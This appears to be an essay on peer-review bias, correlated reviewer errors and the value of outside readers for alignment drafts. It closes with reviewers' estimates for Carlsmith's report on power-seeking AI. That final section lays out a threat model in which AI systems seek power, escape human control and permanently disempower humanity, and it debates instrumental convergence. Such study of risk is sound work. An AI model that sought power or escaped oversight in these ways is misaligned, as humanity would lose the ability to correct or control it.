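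The largest of these comparisons, *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022), covers 7,965 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal accepted 89% of manuscripts whose reviewers all came from the author's list, compared with 67% when the editor had chosen them all. The manuscripts in the two groups may have differed in quality, so the reviewers may not account for the full 22-percentage-point gap. When both kinds of reviewer read the same manuscript, the author-suggested ones scored it 0.22 points higher, on a scale where one point is roughly the difference between major and minor revisions.

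None of this proves that the reviewers were doing favours. Schroter and colleagues thought it more plausible that authors suggest experts who will see why the work matters, while reviewers chosen by editors may be less interested in the question or even want the paper to fail. At *PLOS ONE*, author-suggested reviewers were less likely to accept the invitation (46% against 59%), which would be odd if most of them were friends. However, they had somewhat stronger citation records and may have been busier.

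Authors could also name people they did not want as reviewers, and did so for 24% of the *PLOS ONE* manuscripts. Editors rarely invited them. In about forty cases, an unwanted reviewer and an editor-chosen one read the same manuscript, and the unwanted reviewer scored it 0.80 lower. That is more than three times the gap by which author-suggested reviewers scored higher. Some authors evidently know who will dislike their work. An alignment author who knows this could invite a critic or avoid one.

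Journal editors can correct for kind reviewers, and some seem to do so. When author-suggested and editor-chosen reviewers disagreed in the study by Schroter and colleagues, the final decision matched the author-suggested reviewer's recommendation on 54 manuscripts and the editor-chosen reviewer's on 52. At two of the journals Kowalczuk and colleagues studied, the other reviewers' recommendations predicted the decision better than those of the author-suggested reviewers. Wager and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups' recommendations closed after authors revised their manuscripts, when 65 author-suggested and 66 editor-chosen reviewers recommended acceptance.

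### Co-authors and their co-authors

Joint publications, like an author's suggestions, are a sign of who is close to the author, and researchers can collect them without asking anyone. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, used almost the same set of *PLOS ONE* manuscripts and built a network of 1.8 million people from their joint papers. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of a manuscript's authors was at distance one, a co-author of a co-author at distance two, and everybody else at distance three or more.

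They then compared reviewers of the same manuscript, so that differences in quality between manuscripts could not explain the result. Each step closer to the author raised a reviewer's score by about 0.11 points on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). They estimated that a past co-author would recommend rejection 7.1% of the time, and the most distant reviewers would do so 20.4% of the time.

This evidence is only partly independent of the studies of suggested reviewers. The data came from the same journal, and closeness and nomination largely overlapped, since authors had nominated more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts.

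The finding about reviewers at distance two, the co-authors of an author's co-authors, is the most relevant to alignment drafts. These reviewers scored manuscripts about 0.09 points higher than more distant ones did, even though they had little to gain from being kind, especially at a journal that publishes any sound paper and so doesn't make authors compete for space. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that connected scientists belong to the same school of thought, meaning they share views on which methods and assumptions are valid. They call their arguments suggestive and accept that favouritism plays some part. They also can't tell whether close reviewers are too kind or distant ones too harsh.

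If they are right, an honest reader can miss an objection to a draft's framing because the reader shares the author's assumptions. A rule against asking friends would not help much, since a stranger from the same school of thought would judge the draft the same way.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), however, cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose field was closer to the applicant's judged more harshly. This is evidence against the idea that people simply favour work that resembles their own. But two people can share a topic and disagree about almost everything in it, and a rival who works on that topic knows where the weak points are, whereas co-authors have agreed at least once on what a paper should say. Blinding also removes any reason to be kind to a friend, so the experiment can't show whether kindness between co-authors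 comes from shared assumptions or from loyalty.

Distance from the author explains very little of why reviewers disagree. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers of the same manuscript at 0.19, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Co-authorship distance, together with the reviewers' seniority and number of connections, accounted for less than 1% of the differences between them. An author who asked only past co-authors would still get quite varied opinions. However, varied opinions can share a blind spot, and we can calculate how much this overlap reduces the value of extra readers.

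### How Li separates bias from expertise

A kind judgement may also be correct. Someone who knows a line of work well can see promise in a proposal that looks weak to an outsider, and can also notice when an impressive proposal can't succeed. The economist Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to measure both reviewers' bias and their expertise at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score grant applications.

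In a 2013 draft of the paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li describes her method, which she applied to almost 100,000 applications. She counted a panel member as related to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so comparing applicants who had many related reviewers with those who had few would not work. Li instead used the difference between permanent members, as the NIH calls those who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar qualifications, but permanent members have more influence.

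Suppose two applicants come before the same meeting, each cited by two panel members. Permanent members cited the first applicant, and temporary members cited the second. The applicants should be about equally good, but the members who know the first applicant's work have more influence. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* supports the assumption about quality, since applicants with the same total number of citing members had similar quality whether those members were permanent or temporary.

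Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications, so she matched application titles to papers that the same scientists published soon afterwards and used the citations to those papers. She could do this because NIH standards for preliminary results are so high that applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and they tend to publish it whether or not they are funded.

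Bias and expertise should then affect applicants' chances differently. A biased reviewer raises the chances of every related applicant, while a better-informed reviewer raises those of good applicants and lowers those of weak ones. In an invented example, an unrelated panel funds 30% of good applications and 20% of weak ones. Expertise alone might change that to 40% and 10%, which leaves the average at 25% but makes the panel much better at telling good applications from weak ones. If bias then adds five points to everyone, the rates become 45% and 15%. Researchers who saw only the average rise to 30% would call the panel biased and miss that its judgment had also improved.

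Li found evidence of both bias and expertise. In the published version, according to Teplitskiy and colleagues, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 2.2%. The figure in the 2013 draft was 3.1%. In the draft, the link between an application's quality and its chance of funding was also over 50% stronger when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Li estimated there that treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would lower the quality of the research the NIH funds by 2–3%. In the published abstract, she claims only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

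Her figures leave out harms that build up over time. In an interview for Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li said a researcher who expects a panel to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research. She told the American Economic Association that students from outside a "clubby" field may decide not to enter it. Alignment has a similar problem if newcomers conclude that nobody influential will read their drafts.

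The draft also contains a simple model for interpreting advice from someone with a stake in the outcome. A panel should fund an application if its expected quality exceeds U, the value of spending the money elsewhere. A related reviewer gets a personal benefit, B, when the panel funds work in his area, so he recommends anything he expects to be better than U − B. If U is 60 and B is 15, an unbiased reviewer approves anything above 60 and the related reviewer approves anything above 45. The related reviewer's approval is therefore weaker evidence of quality than an unbiased reviewer's, but his disapproval is stronger evidence against the application, because it means he expects the quality to fall below 45. When B is large enough, the panel does best to ignore his recommendation.

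An alignment author can apply the same reasoning to comments from friends. The author learns fairly little when a close colleague says the draft is ready. But if that colleague says publishing it would be a mistake, the author should probably take the objection more seriously than the same one from a known opponent.

### What carries over to private drafts

All the journal studies used manuscripts from biomedicine or atmospheric science submitted between 2003 and 2012. Most reported finished research with data, whereas alignment drafts often argue about systems that don't exist yet. Reviewers have fewer ways to settle a disagreement about such a draft, so shared assumptions probably matter more.

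The effect should be smaller for private drafts, because commenters don't recommend acceptance or rejection, and journal reviewers' kindness showed up in their recommendations but not in the thoroughness of their reviews. Commenters also don't have to worry that an honest remark will get the paper rejected, and a friend can help by finding errors before the public does. The journal studies give little reason to think that authors choose worse readers than editors do for catching wrong numbers and broken steps in an argument, and Li's results suggest that readers close to the work may be better at it.

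The journal studies did not measure objections to a draft's framing, so two groups of reviewers could get equal quality scores even if only one group ever challenged a paper's starting assumptions. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that their quality scale measures how detailed and thorough a review is, but not whether its criticisms are valid or whether the reviewer spotted the flaws. One item on the scale asks whether the reviewer discussed the importance of the research question. A reviewer who praises the question at length can score as well on that item as one who explains why it is the wrong question. On individual items, Wager and colleagues found that reviewers did best on constructive comments, methods and writing, and worse on originality and the author's interpretation of the results.

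A journal reviewer who thinks a project is misconceived has to choose a recommendation, and may well choose rejection. Author-suggested reviewers recommend rejection less often, and although most rejections have more ordinary causes, some of the difference may come from fewer objections to a project's framing. Readers of a private draft aren't asked for a recommendation, so someone who doubts the whole project can leave many useful comments without giving an overall verdict. This makes readers freer to criticise details, but it also makes it easier for them to keep quiet about the framing.

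People who comment on alignment drafts are also much closer to the author than most journal reviewers. BioMed Central told authors not to suggest anyone from their own institution or any co-author from the last five years. Alignment authors are free to ask such people, and nearly everyone Hubinger thanked was a colleague. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that bias could be larger where the range of reviewers is wider, because editors usually avoid people with close ties to the author.

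If four past co-authors each had a 7.1% chance of advising against publication, and judged independently, the chance that at least one would do so is roughly 25%. For four distant readers at 20.4% each, it is about 60%. The real figures would differ, because commenters are not journal reviewers and their opinions are not independent, but an author who asks only close collaborators could easily get through a whole round of comments without being advised against publication.

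Commenters also know that the author picked them, whereas the reviewers that Wager and colleagues studied did not know who had suggested them unless the author had told them. Someone who accepts a personal invitation to a Google Doc may hope to be invited again. The evidence on signed reviews from the *BMJ* and the BioMed Central journals is mixed, so being named may not make people much kinder. But someone who signs a journal report has a weaker tie to the author than someone who comments on a colleague's draft while the colleague replies in the margin.

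Commenters in a shared document can usually read each other's remarks, so a critic may influence the others. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 research projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. If commenters behave similarly, one sceptic in a document could make several others more critical. However, the evaluators only had to change a score, whereas a commenter might have to tell a friend, in front of other friends, that they had changed their mind.

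When an author shares a draft privately, no editor weighs kind reviews against harsher ones. The nearest equivalent in the journal data is *PLOS ONE* manuscripts whose reviewers all came from the author's list. The journal accepted 89% of those, compared with 79% when the editor had added at least one reviewer and no unwanted reviewer took part. Alignment authors get readers from outside their own list only if they decide to add them or ask someone else to choose them.

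Li's finding that expertise slightly outweighs bias is the best argument in these studies for asking people close to the work. It is weaker evidence that they judge a paper's framing well, because Li measured quality by citations, many of which come from the same research community. If most people who study tests for deception assume that a model stays the same after release, a paper that shares the assumption can collect citations for years and would count as good work by Li's measure.

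## How many independent opinions does a group of similar readers amount to?

An author learns less from a hundred opinions on a draft if the readers tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of readers, which is the number of fully independent readers who would give as much information. They can calculate it using only the number of actual readers and how strongly those readers' errors are correlated.

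In the invented example of tests for deception, the author could ask each commenter what share of deceptive models the tests would catch, and average the answers. If the true share is 70%, a commenter who answers 80% has an error of ten points. The correlation between two readers' errors, r, is 0 if knowing one reader's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always err together. The simplest calculation assumes that r is the same for every pair of readers. It also assumes that each reader's errors average out to zero over many drafts, and that their variance, v, the average squared error, is the same for every reader.

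### Deriving the formula

The variance of the sum of n readers' errors has two parts. Each reader contributes v, which makes nv. Each reader also shares a covariance of rv with each of the n − 1 others, which adds n(n − 1)rv. To turn the sum into an average, the author divides it by n, which divides the variance by n². This leaves

variance of the average = v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent readers, r is 0 and the variance of the average is simply v/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of readers:

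m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Broomell and Budescu (2009, *Why Are Experts Correlated?*) credit this result on dependent experts to Clemen and Winkler (1985, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*). Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)r the design effect. They use it because ten people from one household, for example, tell a pollster less than ten people from ten households.

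Clemen and Winkler found that the upper limits on information from dependent sources "tend to be remarkably low". In the formula, the limit is 1/r independent opinions. Each reader's error has a part that everyone shares, with variance rv, and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)v. Averaging more readers shrinks the individual part towards zero but doesn't reduce the shared part.

| Number of readers | Effective number at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.3 | At r = 0.5 |
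|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

A hundred readers whose opinions have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.3 independent readers, slightly fewer than the 3.6 or so from five readers with a correlation of 0.1. At a correlation of 0.3, adding an eleventh reader to a group of ten adds the equivalent of only about 0.05 independent readers.

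These correlations are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured one for people who comment on alignment drafts, and doing so would be difficult because it would require questions with known answers.

### Correlations measured elsewhere

Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts in other fields. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The figures were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between the experts' opinions, and two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are nearly right, so putting the figures into the formula would make good experts look redundant.

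Their model of why experts agree is more useful here. Experts see much of the same evidence, and similar training leads them to weigh it in similar ways. Alignment researchers may have read many of the same papers and forum posts.

Researchers who use AI models to grade other models' answers can measure how correlated these judges' errors are by testing them on questions with accepted answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The accepted answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In the same comparison,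 human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation, 0.21, among ten AI judges built from five smaller models, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their remaining errors. On the same set of questions, the correlation was about 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from one company, so choosing judges from different companies did almost nothing to make their errors more independent. People differ from AI models in many ways, but the employers on an acknowledgment list may be an equally poor guide to how independent the readers' opinions are.

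### When the similar readers are still better

The formula compares groups whose members are equally accurate, but outsiders often know less about the subject, and the NIH evidence suggests that reviewers close to the work can judge its quality better. If each insider's error has variance v and each outsider's has variance 2v, the average of the hundred insiders has a variance of 0.31v and the average of the five outsiders 0.56v. The insiders' average is more precise even though they count as fewer independent readers. Even five insiders would have a more precise average than the five outsiders, with a variance of 0.44v.

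The comparison changes if the insiders share a lean, meaning they tend to err in the same direction on draft after draft. For example, people who build tests for deception might all overestimate what the tests catch. Averaging the insiders' opinions doesn't reduce the lean. Nor does r measure it, because a correlation measures how errors vary around their average, and the lean is that average.

Suppose a single insider's errors typically vary by ten points around the lean. With no lean, the average of the hundred insiders would typically be wrong by 5.5 points and the average of the five outsiders by 7.5. If the insiders overestimate by ten points on average, their typical error rises to 11.4 points and the outsiders' average is more accurate. The two groups are about equally accurate when the lean is five points. This assumes that the outsiders have no lean, but people who think the risks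 of AI are exaggerated could all err in the same direction too.

A bias shared by a group of readers isn't a reason to ask fewer of them. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied when a group's combined judgment is more accurate than a randomly chosen member's. They reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had given people information that biased their predictions of sports results. The group's combined predictions were not very accurate, but still better than a typical member's.

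They also showed that the most valuable person to add to a group can be someone less skilled whose predictions differ systematically from everyone else's. Groups do best when their members' errors are negatively correlated, so that one person tends to be too high when another is too low. By the formula, five readers whose errors had a correlation of −0.1 would be worth 8.3 independent readers.

A higher effective number of judges doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel of eleven counted as 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. Three leading models from different companies counted as only 1.4, yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

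### The chance that someone catches a flaw

Authors seldom average their readers' opinions. They mostly want somebody to notice what is wrong, and for that a single reader can be enough.

Suppose a draft has one serious flaw and each of a hundred readers independently has a 5% chance of noticing it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 99.4%. This is the best argument for a long list of commenters, because it holds even if none of them is especially perceptive.

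The calculation assumes that all hundred people read the part with the flaw. Long documents rarely get that much attention, and a technical appendix may get very little. This may have happened with the timelines appendix to AI 2027. If only three people read that part, the chance that someone notices the flaw falls to 14%, no matter how many people the author thanks.

A shared blind spot limits the chance that someone notices a flaw in a different way. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the flaw lies in an assumption none of the hundred readers would question, such as the assumption that a model stays the same after release. Then the chance that at least one of them notices it can't exceed 60%, even if they all read every word.

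If similar readers miss a flaw through inattention, the author can ask more of them to read the neglected part, but a shared blind spot calls for outsiders. Having twenty people read that part carefully instead of three raises the chance of catching the flaw from 14% to 64%. With a shared blind spot, a second hundred similar readers would raise the chance only from 59.6% to 60%, while five outsiders who each had a 5% chance of noticing the flaw, wherever it lay, would raise it to about 69%.

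An author can sometimes tell whether a draft has had too little careful reading or its readers share a blind spot. If a section of a shared document has no comments, few people may have read it carefully, and the author can ask whether they did. A shared blind spot is harder to detect, because people who have it may still read the section closely and improve its wording. If a critic points out a mistake after publication and the original readers agree at once, they probably hadn't read that part carefully. If they insist that it isn't a mistake, they may share the author's assumption, though the critic may also be wrong.

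Correlation is a poor way to detect blind spots of this kind. In the example with the 40% chance, each reader has a 3% overall chance of noticing the flaw, and the correlation between two readers' success is only about 0.02. Anyone who measured that correlation would probably conclude that the readers were almost independent. But a hundred truly independent readers with a 3% chance each would catch the flaw 95% of the time, and these readers catch it at most 60% of the time.

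### Majority verdicts

Readers may also tell the author whether the draft is ready to publish, and the author may go along with the majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and 98% of the time with 101.

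If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This may apply to a group that shares a false assumption when a question depends on that assumption, even if its members are right about most other things.

The theorem also requires independent votes. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Overall, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

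However, the effective number of readers can't replace the number of voters in Condorcet's theorem, because how well a majority performs depends on why the votes are correlated. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a group whose members all copy a single opinion some of the time and otherwise decide independently. If 101 people who are each right 60% of the time copy one opinion on 30% of questions, the correlation between their votes is 0.3 and they count as 3.3 independent readers. A majority of three independent voters would be right 65% of the time, but this group's majority is right about 87% of the time, because its members decide independently on the other 70% of questions.

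The formula can also be wrong in the other direction. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated among a few judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority verdicts became less reliable.

### Can diversity beat ability?

The arguments for outsiders so far depend on particular numbers. Hong and Page (2004) made a more general claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They summarised it as "diversity trumps ability" and supported it with a computer simulation and a theorem.

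In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and simple programs search for high values. Each program has a list of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points at those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three points has a higher value. In a group, each program starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no program in the group can find a higher value from the current point.

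Hong and Page compared the ten programs that did best on their own with ten picked at random. When steps could be up to 20 points long, the best ten reached an average value of 93.5 and the random ten reached 96.1. The best programs had similar lists of steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. When steps could be up to 12 points long, the random group's average was about 2 higher with groups of ten. That lead shrank to about 1 with groups of twenty, because the larger group of best programs was more varied.

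The programs in the random group were almost as able as the best ones. In a typical run with steps of up to 12 points, the best of all the programs scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. An alignment author who replaces a specialist with a stranger may lose much more ability than that. Hong and Page also left communication out of their model, and acknowledged that people who see a problem very differently may struggle to understand each other's solutions.

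Hong and Page's theorem concerns a pool of solvers, none of whom can always find the best answer alone. It assumes that whenever one solver gets stuck on a worse answer, another can improve it, and that one solver is better than all the rest. Hong and Page concluded that if the pool and the groups are large enough, a randomly drawn group will outperform a group of the best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated. Her counterexample has two equally good answers, and solvers move between them without improving. Requiring every answer to have a different value fixes this, but she argued that the corrected theorem is trivial.

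She illustrated her argument with a die whose six faces each stand for a solver. If you pick a group by rolling the die fifty times, it will almost certainly include all six solvers, who by assumption can always find the best answer together. If you instead roll it 10,000 times and keep the best fifty results, you get fifty copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The varied group does better because the members of the other group are identical. Hong and Page had said that this was a side effect of their simplified version, and that in a more general one the best solvers would be similar but not identical.

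Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but disputed the explanation. If variety caused the random group's success, groups chosen to be as varied as possible should do better still. She built such groups using Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, and they all did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

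Other researchers disagree about how much Thompson's critique weakens the Hong-Page theorem. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but finds her point about randomness valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and argues that the dispute shows a need for better measures of diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends Thompson's critique and offers a theorem with revised assumptions in which ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show whether or when it does.

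That last conclusion seems right, and an alignment author shouldn't treat the theorem as proof that outsiders will improve a draft. Hong and Page also observed that a group gets stuck only where all its members get stuck. This doesn't depend on the theorem, and it explains how a long list of similar readers can all miss the same flaw. But variety within a pool of readers may not be enough to find the flaw. Thompson pointed out that in the simulation with steps of up to 20, no program can check a point more than 20 ahead. If the highest value on the circle is more than 20 points ahead of the second highest, all 6,840 possible programs will get stuck at the second highest, and no choice among them will help.

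Hong and Page's programs also all score answers the same way, so as soon as one finds a better answer, the others accept it. An author may not accept an objection to a draft's framing so readily.

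## What happened when one report on AI risk went to different groups of reviewers?

Two groups of invited reviewers filled in almost the same questionnaire about a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and their estimates are public. Outsiders can therefore see how far the reviewers disagreed, which usually isn't possible with alignment drafts because their readers seldom all answer the same questions.

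In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it is that AI systems will escape human control and permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the report for his employer, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

### Six premises and a 5% risk

He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They will also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people (65%).
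2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems people deploy will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

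Carlsmith estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, so he could multiply them. The running product is 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 14% after four, 5.4% after five and 5.1% after all six. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

He treated the result as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. He also warned that the people he talked to most about these issues, including friends and colleagues, were "heavily selected" for being concerned about them. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways that were hard to correct.

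### The reviewers Open Philanthropy chose

The reviewers assessed a draft that Carlsmith had posted publicly in April 2021, after 22 people had given him input on earlier stages. Open Philanthropy sent the reviewers a list of questions, including whether the framing of the report's main project made sense to them. They emailed their answers to one of Carlsmith's colleagues and could tell the colleague anything they didn't want to tell Carlsmith. Anyone who wanted to mark up the text did so in a separate copy.

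These arrangements avoided several obstacles to objecting to a draft's framing in a shared Google Doc. Reviewers had an obvious place for such an objection and no audience of other commenters. But the questionnaire also included questions about the probabilities of Carlsmith's own premises, so even reviewers who disliked his way of dividing up the problem had to decide whether to use it.

In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2021) published ten of the reviews that December and later added two more, with some of his replies. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. Carlsmith didn't say how Open Philanthropy had picked the reviewers, or whether anyone had refused.

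Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are academic philosophers. Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland later co-wrote AI 2027. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Neel Nanda and two anonymous reviewers.

| Reviewer | Estimated risk by 2070 | One of the reviewer's main points |
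|---|---|---|
| Soares | Over 77% | Society will respond badly even if alignment isn't especially hard |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | There are many ways to get no useful warning |
| Lifland | 30% | The report should ask how the world could reach safety |
| Levinstein | 12% | Well-behaved AI systems might balance the others |
| Nanda | 9% | Biases, as well as rational calculation, affect decisions to deploy AI |
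| Tarsney | 3.5% | People may avoid the most damaging failures |
| Wallace | 2% | Building such systems may require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early failures will prompt corrections |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Competing powers will keep a rogue system in check |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | It may be easy to train AI systems not to seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | The report neglects links with human misuse of AI |
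| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Permanent disempowerment is very unlikely |

The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Excluding Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread one of the premises, the estimates still range from 0.4% to over 77%. The median of all twelve is 2.75%, a little over half of Carlsmith's figure, but a few very high estimates raise the mean to about 17%.

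Open Philanthropy, a funder at the centre of the field, therefore found both reviewers who thought its employee Carlsmith was far too worried and reviewers who thought he was far too calm. It might have missed this disagreement with a smaller panel. If it had picked three of these twelve reviewers at random, there would have been about a one in five chance that all three gave estimates on the same side of Carlsmith's 5%.

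Some of the disagreement was between people he had already consulted. His acknowledgments list Garfinkel and Soares among the 22 people he thanked for input on earlier stages, but don't show that their estimates differ by a factor of almost 200.

Insiders also objected to the report's framing. Garfinkel, in his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, praised the report's clarity but questioned its picture of what a dangerous AI would be. He argued that large organisations do most engineering and science, so the AI equivalent might be a network of separate systems. The danger might then come from how people connect the systems, and much of Carlsmith's discussion of how training goes wrong would matter less. Carlsmith called this an important and useful point, though he suspected that much of the useful thinking would still happen inside the individual systems. Garfinkel had read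 earlier drafts, and said the report would have changed his mind more if he hadn't already known many of its arguments.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described himself as less steeped in the debate. He compared a misaligned AI to China, a powerful agent whose aims he considered badly misaligned but which other countries keep in check. Carlsmith replied that competition among the powerful doesn't protect everyone else. Humans constantly compete with each other, and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a group.

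### Do six steps make the risk look too small?

The most discussed objection was to multiplying the probabilities of each step. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that an author who splits an argument into n steps, and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each, will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method.

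Conditional probabilities are supposed to prevent this. If the early premises turn out to be true, whatever made them true may also make the later ones true. People careless enough to deploy dangerous systems are probably also bad at containing them. The later probabilities should then be close to 100%, but people hesitate to give numbers that high.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on a series of conditions, when survival might also depend on several. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone who gave those conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%.

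Carlsmith answered that some arguments do need several things to be true, and that the skill is in dividing them where the real uncertainties are. He thought the case for AI catastrophe needed at least about three premises: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. In an appendix to his report, he multiplies the probabilities in a three-premise version, 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. He also doubted that survival required all three of Soares's conditions, since people might get by with less time or a less competent research culture.

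Judging by the reviewers' own numbers, Soares seems to have identified a real effect, but one too small to explain his disagreement with Carlsmith. Soares's probabilities for three premises multiplied to 77%, and when he quickly filled in all six, he got 69%. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiplied to about 44%, although his overall estimate was 65%. Those gaps are worth correcting, but nearly all of the difference between 5% and 77% comes from different beliefs about the premises. Soares thought so too, and spent most of his review on the premises.

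Some public comments on the draft argued for Carlsmith's method. One commenter said that good forecasters often break questions into parts, as he did, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Another pointed out that most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen, so the case for expecting this one depends on an argument with several parts that could fail. The same commenter agreed that if several of those parts had a single cause, it would be better to discuss that cause directly.

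Lifland raised a related objection about the framing. In a strategy board game, he said, players look for "win conditions", positions from which they are fairly sure to win. He thought Carlsmith should likewise ask how the world could reach a lasting state in which nobody deploys an AI that takes over. The six premises instead encourage readers to imagine one or a few systems and ask whether they would succeed. That makes it easy to forget how many companies and governments would have to avoid deploying such an AI, year after year.

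Carlsmith accepted that such a state was necessary and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other dangers, including human misuse of well-behaved AI. Lifland agreed this would make the project harder but still wanted to know which states would be stable. Lifland's 30% estimate came from Carlsmith's six premises, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at around 35–40%.

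Soares recalled that he and his colleagues had criticised an earlier draft for its many steps, and thought the appendix might be a response. Carlsmith also warns in the main text that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can push an estimate down. He published the objection but kept the six-premise structure, which his reviewers and readers then used.

### Thorstad's much lower estimate

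Thorstad used the same six premises and reached the opposite conclusion from Soares. He was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that advanced systems would arrive by 2070 and that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. But he gave a 0.1% chance that systems which don't seek power would be much harder to build, and a 0.5% chance that power-seeking would grow until humanity had permanently lost power. Carlsmith gave each of these premises 40%.

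He wanted the report to argue more fully for instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any goal would find power useful and so have a reason to seek it. Much of the report depends on this claim. If it is weak, an AI with slightly wrong goals is more likely to work badly than to work against people. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad later set out five challenges to mathematical arguments for the claim and applied them to a model that Soares had co-written.

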